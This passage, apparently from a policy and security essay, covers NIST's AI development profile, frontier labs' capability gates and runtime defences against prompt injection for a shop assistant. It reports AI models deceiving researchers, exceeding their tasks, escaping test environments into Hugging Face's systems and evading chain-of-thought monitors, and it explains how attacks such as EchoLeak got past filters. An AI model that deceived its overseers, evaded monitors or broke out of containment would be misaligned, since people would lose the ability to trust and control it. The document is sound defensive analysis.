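Deployment and operation are also outside the scope, which runs from collecting data to building a model into other software. Booth and colleagues go beyond this scope in RV.1.1, where they recommend that organisations monitor all of a model's inputs and outputs for security problems, since much of that monitoring would take place after release.

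NIST published a draft in April 2024, took comments until June 2 and issued the final version on July 26. NIST's (2024) list of commenters includes Google, OpenAI, IBM and several AI security companies. Some commenters thought the software approach needed to go further.

M3AAWG's *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, from an industry association that works against online abuse, objected to the profile's life cycle. It suggested presenting the profile as part of an AI development life cycle, to bring out steps that ordinary software lacks, such as collecting training data. In the final version, Booth and colleagues keep a general software life cycle for consistency with the SSDF and encourage readers to adapt it to any machine-learning life cycle they use. This seems reasonable for a firm that buys a model and mostly writes ordinary code, but it helps less at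 a company that trains models, where the most important decisions may come before there is any program to test.

M3AAWG also asked for more detail on supply chains, since most organisations will get their AI models or systems from someone else. IBM similarly wanted a clear division of responsibilities between model providers, system producers and acquirers across the profile's practices and tasks (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). Booth and colleagues say these parties will probably share responsibility and can divide it by agreement, but the table does not assign tasks to them. For the shop assistant, the model's producer is best placed to protect the weights. Red-teaming is harder to assign, because the producer cannot test the firm's refund tool. If their agreement does not mention red-teaming, each may assume the other has done it.

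OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps smaller technology firms take part in policymaking, wanted NIST to cover risks that extend beyond a model's development. It asked for continuous monitoring of AI systems and for automated tools to work alongside human red-teamers. It also wanted separate methods and terms for security tests and for tests that look for harms such as discrimination.

OpenPolicy's comments quote parts of the draft, so some of the changes are visible. The draft's PO.4.1 had the suggestion about human approval but not the recommendation on guardrails throughout development, which is in the final version. But another change went against OpenPolicy's request for a wider scope. Booth and colleagues added the words "during model development" to the draft's recommendation to monitor and limit use of a model by its users.

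OpenPolicy has a good case for monitoring, because attackers keep inventing methods after a release and no earlier test can include them all. NIST could reply that it already had other guidance on how to operate systems and on wider AI risks, and that a single document covering everything would be harder to use. But a firm then has to put the guidance together from several publications.

### The profile's status and NIST's later work

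President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he described his predecessor's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". NIST nevertheless still listed the profile as final at the end of May 2026, with no notice of withdrawal, and it cites a separate law on federal information security as its authority for the publication. Companies outside government never had to follow the profile, so the revocation did not change their obligations. The profile still takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the revoked order, but it reprints that definition in its glossary.

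NIST has since published one finished document that helps with planning tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI models and defences against them. The AI profile refers readers to the previous edition, which classifies attacks by features such as the stage at which they happen and the attacker's goals and capabilities. With these terms, the shop assistant's testers could describe an attacker who acts after training, wants money, and can post reviews but cannot read the firm's instructions. Another firm could then tell whether it had tested against the same kind of attacker. Vassilev and colleagues intend this common language to inform later standards and practice guides, so it doesn't replace a guide to running the tests.

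Two other unfinished projects would extend NIST's guidance to AI systems in use. Their names have changed. An order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to change earlier documents, so the AI profile keeps its title.

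The first project, originally called the Cyber AI Profile, is now the Cyber SI Profile. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations use to manage security across all their operations. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first area would be the most relevant to the shop assistant. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May, but in autumn 2026 its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

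The second project is a set of control overlays. An overlay is a fully specified set of controls, with guidance, adapted for a particular use from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. Overlays could therefore be more specific than the AI profile, which has no implementation examples. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five proposed uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single AI agents (systems that can act through tools), groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST plans to draw on the AI profile for the overlays, which is further evidence that it still regards the profile as current.

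NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive models, such as one that estimates whether an order is fraudulent. The project page, as updated on October 20, 2026, listed the concept paper and the outline but no public draft. The overlays for generative assistants and single agents would best fit the shop assistant, but NIST had not released an outline of either.

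## The case for separate AI gates: capability thresholds at frontier developers

NIST's AI profile is about protecting a model and finding its flaws. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also worry about models with no flaw in that sense. For example, a model could competently find an unreported security hole in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it, simply because someone asked. If nobody had poisoned the model's training data, stolen its weights or tricked it with a planted review, a scan of the model would find nothing wrong, because the danger is what it can do for whoever asks.

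People who favour separate gates argue that the usual security tests are the wrong way to measure dangerous abilities. Testers of the shop assistant check whether they can get a refund, but testers of a dangerous ability have to find out how much the model could do for a skilled attacker who had got past its refusals. The remedy also differs, because a model that finds vulnerabilities for attackers can find them for defenders too. Its producer cannot remove the skill without losing something useful, so it has to decide who may use it and under what supervision. Most of the people at risk have no connection to the company, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to the manager responsible for the launch date.

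Developers therefore set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards or withhold a model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists capability thresholds first among the components that these policies share.

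### How OpenAI's gate works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

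Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

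The process before a release has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a capable attacker could get from it.
2. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as red-teaming by experts.
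3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for further tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or narrower conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
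5. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Developers usually do this in a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards that comes out with the model.

OpenAI's process is close to what the SSDF recommends under PO.4, which is to set criteria beforehand, gather evidence, and record the decision. But OpenAI also states who decides, which NIST leaves open, and it covers more kinds of change. The AI profile by Booth and colleagues names retraining and new data as reasons to test again, while OpenAI includes any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as adding a major feature or letting customers fine-tune it.

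The process still depends heavily on judgment. The advisory group weighs the test scores against the other information it has and decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model that passes could exceed the threshold months later if it is given better tools, even if its weights haven't changed.

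### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first policy also set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, has been in place since July 8. The policy's two main instruments are now the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals and plans for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic evaluates how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their abilities and the measures in place. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model.

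A report on all of a company's systems can cover matters that tests of a single model would miss, such as how well the company protects its weights. Whether the report stops a release depends on what the company has promised to do about the findings and who can insist that it does so. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of Risk Reports, and an update later in 2026 also requires the company to regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors.

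Google DeepMind's process is more like OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, identifies Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Early-warning tests check for signs that a model is approaching a critical level. The company then conducts a broader assessment and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can broadly deploy a model.

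Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the model that found the hospital's security hole might claim that only vetted defenders can use its hacking skills. The developer would support this with evidence about the vetting and about testers' attempts to get around it. If a tester got around the vetting, the argument would fail, however well the model had done on everything else. A safety case demands more than a list of passed tests because the developer must also explain why the tests are enough.

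The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin. It also notes that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's gate had its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

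Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tests of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in its training data, so staff built a second set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and it broke the protections of both. The designation therefore rested on much more than one benchmark, which was sensible because a perfect score could not show how far Astra's ability exceeded what the benchmark tested.

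OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop a task when the model seems to be exceeding its authority, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. When Astra came out on September 3, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* adds that users on the free and cheapest plans got no access to the model.

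The threshold was one reason Astra came out later and with fewer functions for most customers. Some of the delay also came from the response to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

The rule for Critical models was also incomplete. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were still unspecified. In mid-August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level already, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, the company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient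 for release. *Path to Astra* describes these safeguards at length but does not set out a general standard they had to meet. OpenAI had published the threshold for a halt without publishing what safeguards would be enough, and it was working that out while parts of Astra's development and release were on hold. A firm that runs the AI profile's tests before setting its release criteria will be in the same position.

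OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence that outsiders can use to check the release decision, including unfavorable results. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. A week after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

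The card is also useful to the firm behind the shop assistant. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections planted in outside material, up from 96.23%. About one attempt in 500 still worked. No capability threshold covers those failures, because a stolen refund falls far short of severe harm, so the firm needs its ordinary gates however carefully OpenAI runs its own.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had hoped the model would work much better without human help, which would also have given it more chances to do harm unnoticed.

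The reported problem was GPT-6.1's conduct, and the account does not mention a new capability threshold. However, the test results would have ruled out one argument that OpenAI allows in a Safeguards Report, that the model consistently understands and follows its instructions. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important release, but weaker evidence about the formal process, because the account comes from a newspaper and omits which tests the model failed and who made the decision.

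### Gates before release

The Hugging Face breach happened before any release decision. Gulf News reports that it involved two models OpenAI was testing, neither of which was Astra. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Meta made a similar disclosure and attributed the breach to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to a news article republished by US Rep. Lieu's office. A gate at release would have come too late in all of these cases.

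Tests of dangerous abilities inherently carry this risk. Testers take a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it tools and ask it to attack something. If the test environment has a way out, a capable model may find it.

The SSDF already covers part of this. Under PO.5, Souppaya and colleagues recommend separating and protecting each environment in which a team develops, builds or tests software. The usual worry is an intruder getting in, but the same barriers can keep a program from getting out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed after the breach:

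- It required stronger isolation for any code that a model writes.
- It put more controls between risky work and the internet, so that one compromised service would not open the way out.
- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing access rights.

Any engineer who has worked through PO.5 would recognise these measures. They support treating AI models as software, because much of the response was ordinary security engineering, even though the danger came from a new ability.

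OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and send anything suspicious to a slower, more thorough automated review. If the review finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

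OpenAI has also put a gate before internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group inside the company had started using. This use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. For Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developer intends, before wide internal use. A period of restricted use followed. This period matters because the evaluation can only catch failures that somebody has thought to test for. It serves the same purpose as the staged releases in NIST's draft of SSDF 1.2, with the company's own staff as the first users.

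The earliest gate comes before training. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Staff first did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The company restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

A developer could turn this kind of hold into a safety case for training, which is a written argument, approved before the run starts, that the run is acceptably safe. It would be harder to write than a safety case for release because the finished model does not exist yet. The argument about containment could be strong, since engineers can test the barriers in advance by attacking them. The argument about the model's behaviour would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, and OpenAI's experience with its long-task model shows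 that even tests on a finished model can miss failures. A cautious developer would therefore rely more on containment.

### Who sets the thresholds

The main objection to all these gates is that the developer writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. The usual example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

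GovAI partly defends the rewrite. Its analysts think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, and they write that the net effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. GovAI's defence of Anthropic's candour is fair, but in making it GovAI concedes the critics' main point, that a voluntary threshold lasts only as long as the company is willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it.

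OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The announcement would make the decision visible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

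Defenders of company gates reply that outsiders can check the work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research both evaluated Astra's alignment, and OpenAI described their evaluations in the system card. Under its framework, however, OpenAI seeks outside tests of dangerous abilities only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible. Evaluators embedded in the company could see more, including failed tests, training runs and models that never get a system card, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. They could also notice if managers began to reinterpret a threshold as a model approached it.

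An evaluator can find a problem without having the power to stop a release. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory federal review in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a deployment under this plan, and that a developer could proceed if the agency missed its deadline. Completing the review before release would therefore depend on CAISI having the staff and tools to finish on time.

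## The case for relying on output validation and limited permissions

About one planted prompt injection in 500 still worked against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests. Suppose a planted review has the same chance of working against the shop assistant, which reads it 500 times while answering customers' questions. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one produces a refund for the attacker is about 63%. More training might lower the rate and more testing might find other attacks, but testers can't try every input, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

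The case for output validation and limited permissions rests on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so the firm has to build the rest of the assistant so that a fooled model can do little damage. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

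Web programmers already distrust anything a visitor types into a form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a security group's list of ten risks for language model applications, recommends the same approach to the model, which developers should treat "as any other user". Anyone who can influence a model's input can influence its output, so connecting the model to a refund tool gives that person indirect access to refunds. NIST's AI profile also recommends validating outputs, under PW.5.1, but leaves the methods to the firm.

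### Valid requests for the wrong refund

To issue a refund, the assistant's model writes a short request in a structured format with named fields, usually JSON. The firm writes a schema that specifies which fields the request must have and what each may contain. A refund request might need an order number, an amount and an account number. The refund tool checks each request against the schema and rejects any that has a missing field or a sentence where the amount should be. This protects the tool from input it was not built to handle.

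The firm can also prevent most format errors with constrained decoding. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software removes those that would break the format before picking one. Where the amount belongs, for example, only digits and a decimal point remain. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes this as a guarantee of structure and examines whether it harms the content. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped weaker models but cut one large model's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%.

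A firm that rents its model also depends on the provider to apply the constraint properly. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) includes a small comparison in which the researchers passed the schema to the providers of three models to enforce. Between 4% and 19% of the outputs still failed the format check. The refund tool should therefore check the format itself, even if the provider promises to enforce it.

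Suppose a planted review leads the model to request a $40 refund for order 1041, payable to the attacker's account. The order exists, the customer paid $40 for it ten days ago, and the account number has the right number of digits. The request passes the schema and the firm's checks on the amount and the 30-day limit.

Models also put wrong values in correctly formatted output when nobody is attacking them. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* passed the format check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

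### Permissions and checks on tool calls

The simplest way to stop the $40 refund is to remove the account number from the request. If the refund tool can only return money to the card that paid for the order, the model cannot send it anywhere else. This is an example of least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs.

The firm would also write an allow-list of the tools the assistant may call, and the software would refuse all others. The assistant needs to look up orders and search reviews. It probably does not need to change delivery addresses, so the firm should leave that tool out even if a customer might occasionally find it useful.

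The next step is to check a tool's arguments (the values in the request). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that a customer might trick into returning someone else's order. One of their remedies is to block the chatbot from other customers' data for the whole session. The firm's programmer forgot this same ownership check in the order lookup app. The code should take the customer's identity from her login, because the model's output could name anyone.

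*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Before an agent sends, pays or changes anything, the software checks that the user's own request contains every value that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. "Refund order 1041" would satisfy the rule for the order number. If the customer wrote "Refund my last order" instead, the number would appear only in the database, so the software would ask the customer to confirm it.

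These checks miss harmful actions that look like permitted ones. The model could still refund the customer's own card when she had asked only about reviews. A dishonest customer could persuade it to refund a kettle she means to keep. The firm could require a warehouse record of the returned kettle, which the customer cannot create by typing. It could also cap refunds at, say, $500 a day across the shop and send any beyond that to staff. With a cap, the firm knows in advance the most an attacker can take in a day, even with a method nobody has thought of, though the cap does not stop the attack itself.

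### Output that another program reads

The assistant's replies also go to programs that may treat part of the text as a command. OWASP recommends encoding the text for the program that will receive it, since characters that are harmless in one place may be dangerous in another:

- For a browser, the firm replaces the characters that could start a program.
- For a database, it uses parameterised queries, which send the command and the model's text separately.
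- For a shell, the program through which an operating system takes typed commands, it should avoid building a command out of the model's text. It can write the command itself and pass the text as a single value.

Encoding works well when the model supplies only a value, but it cannot help if the firm lets the model write the whole command. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks a chat feature to write a query that deletes every table in a database. There is no trusted command to keep separate from the model's text, so the firm has to rely on permissions, such as a database account that can read orders but not delete them.

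Encoding also does not change what the text means, so a correctly encoded link to a fraudulent website still leads there. OWASP therefore also recommends a content security policy, in which the firm lists the places from which the browser may load a page's content.

A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how such controls can fail together. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak confidential information to a server outside the company. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, the name Aim Security gave the flaw, describe three safeguards that failed:

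- A classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming text did not recognise this one.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not cover every way of writing a link.
- The content security policy allowed a Microsoft service that could itself fetch content from elsewhere.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. The company reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

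EchoLeak supports the assumption that some attacks will get past an input filter. But the other two safeguards, which were output controls of the kind this approach relies on, also failed. The link filter blocked only the links it recognised as forbidden. A filter that removed every link except those the firm had generated itself would have been harder to get around, though less convenient for employees. The policy had the opposite problem, because it allowed a destination regardless of what that destination could do.

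### Classifiers and their false alarms

Sometimes the reply itself is harmful, as when a customer uses a story about two hackers to get malicious code from the assistant. There is no tool call to refuse, so the firm needs a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. A simple classifier can search for secrets with a known format, such as card numbers, but it will miss a number that the model has spelled out in words. Judging whether a paragraph contains dangerous advice usually takes a trained model, which will block some safe replies and allow some dangerous ones.

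The number of mistakes a classifier makes depends on how rare bad outputs are. Suppose the assistant produces 100,000 outputs a day and 1 in 1,000 is bad, so there are 100 bad outputs and 99,900 good ones. A classifier that detects 95% of the bad ones catches 95 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, that adds 999 false alarms. Of the 1,094 outputs it flags, only 95, or about 9%, are bad.

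Checking every flag for one minute would take a person about 18 hours a day. If the firm blocks every flagged output instead, 999 customers a day lose a good answer. Raising detection to 99% would catch four more bad outputs and leave the share of correct flags at about 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half. When a classifier looks for something rare, its false alarm rate largely determines whether staff can handle the flags.

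Anthropic has reported a large drop in refusals caused by its jailbreak classifiers. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, with a computing overhead of 3.5% relative to the previous generation. In the newer system, a simple probe screens every conversation, and a larger classifier provides the second stage.

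A second stage can also let more bad outputs through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's programming agent may carry out an action. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that rechecked those flags reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of only 52 real examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for permission.

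That classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes web pages and files because an attacker could plant instructions for the classifier in them, and it removes the agent's explanations because they might be persuasive and wrong. The firm could do the same for refunds by showing a classifier the customer's request and the model's proposed action, without the reviews.

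### Checking answers against their sources

An assistant can also do harm by making a false statement. If it tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when the shop's policy allows 30, it makes no tool call, and the statement contains nothing that a classifier for dangerous content is designed to detect.

The firm can require the model to name the passage that supports each claim. Ordinary code then checks that the passage exists and that any quotation matches it, and a second model judges whether the passage supports the claim. The code is reliable, but it can't detect an irrelevant quotation, such as a real sentence about furniture in an answer about kettles. The second model catches some of these errors but also makes mistakes. Neither check helps if the source is false, as with a planted review, because both only compare the answer with the source.

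It is better to have ordinary code insert prices, dates and return periods from the shop's database into the reply. The firm then has to check only that the model selected the right value to insert.

### Human approval

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when people are asked to approve important actions as a safeguard, those who are tired or overloaded will approve unsafe ones. A large test of programmers' habits suggests they are right.

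Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

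Anthropic was making the case for a product feature, and the testers were not working on their own code. They may have been less careful than an employee with a real database at risk. Even so, 13.6% is a poor result for a safeguard that many systems use as their last. People were more critical when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans.

The shop should therefore ask for approval rarely, perhaps only for refunds above $200. The employee should see the order, amount and destination recorded in the database, because a manipulated model's summary might make a suspicious refund look routine.

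### Keeping instructions apart from data

The methods so far inspect what a model produces after it has read hostile text. Another approach is to design the system so that the model that chooses the actions never reads that text. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its two models, its labels on data and its policy checks. If a customer asked a CaMeL-style shop assistant to email her a summary of what other buyers thought of a kettle, it would work like this:

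1. A planning model sees her request and the list of tools, but no reviews. It writes a short program to fetch the reviews, summarise them and email the summary to her.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it fetches the reviews, it labels them as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary. The summary keeps the untrusted label.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks a policy that the firm has written, which might allow untrusted text to go to the customer's own address but nowhere else.

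The planted review can spoil the summary but cannot cause a refund, because the program has no refund step and the review arrives too late to add one.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a remaining weakness of this design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The design fixes which actions can happen and in what order, but hostile text can still change the values that pass through the program. Suppose the customer had asked the assistant to start a return if other buyers reported leaks. The program would then have one branch that starts the return and one that doesn't, and a false review could determine which one runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They built two such attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and both got past the extra checks the researchers added.

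*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and the software tracks whether anything untrusted has entered the planner's context. If it has, the policy can forbid consequential actions. To avoid triggering that restriction, FIDES can store untrusted text, such as a review, outside the planner's context and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it, such as one with a yes-or-no answer.

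A shop with a short list of services may need neither system. It can use what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, in which the model only translates a customer's request into one of several fixed actions, such as sending a link to her last order. The model never receives the results, so text planted in them cannot influence it. But the customer gets no help with a request that the developers did not foresee.

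### Testing the validator before release

At the release gate, the firm tests whether its runtime checks work. For the refund tool, it might require that:

- an ordinary refund goes through
- the tool refuses a refund on someone else's order, on day 31 or for more than the price
- no refund goes out if the check crashes, takes too long or cannot reach the order database
- the assistant's login cannot reach the payment system by any route that avoids the check.

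The third condition is that the check fails closed, meaning that the action does not happen when the check is not working. A check that fails open lets everything through during a failure, which an attacker may be able to cause deliberately. Failing closed also has a drawback, because a broken database would stop every refund until staff could take over. Anthropic's programming agent similarly stops and asks the user after the classifier refuses its actions three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. If no user is there, the process ends.

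Testers can run these tests without fooling the model. They write the malicious refund request themselves and send it straight to the tool, which returns the same result every time. Fowler's rule that one failed test fails the build works here, although it is hard to apply to a model. The rule does not work for a classifier, which will always miss some attacks, so the firm needs to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

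Passing the gate shows only that the code enforces the rules the firm wrote. If the firm didn't think to write a rule about the destination account, the code will pass every test and still send the $40 to the attacker.

### Measured protection and its price

Xu and colleagues compared several of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. They used 15 openly available models, 13 of them small. In the table, tokens are the text fragments a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it.

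| Defence | What the software enforces | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions that the agent's model writes | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls that the model writes | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Planned steps and a checklist for arguments, also from the model | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
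| CaMeL | A program from the model, under fixed data policies | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Rules that code derives from the tools' descriptions | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL cut successful attacks by more than 99%, but the agents completed only about half as many tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Progent preserved more of the agents' usefulness but let through more attacks. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to write. Mistakes in the permissions let attacks through, whereas mistakes in the program usually keep it from running, so neither the customer's task nor the attack is carried out.

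Small models make many such mistakes. One failed to produce a working program for CaMeL in 68% of its tasks, so a firm with a stronger model should lose less than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues also built CapLite themselves, and its score of zero excludes attacks that only try to put a sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite does not defend against.

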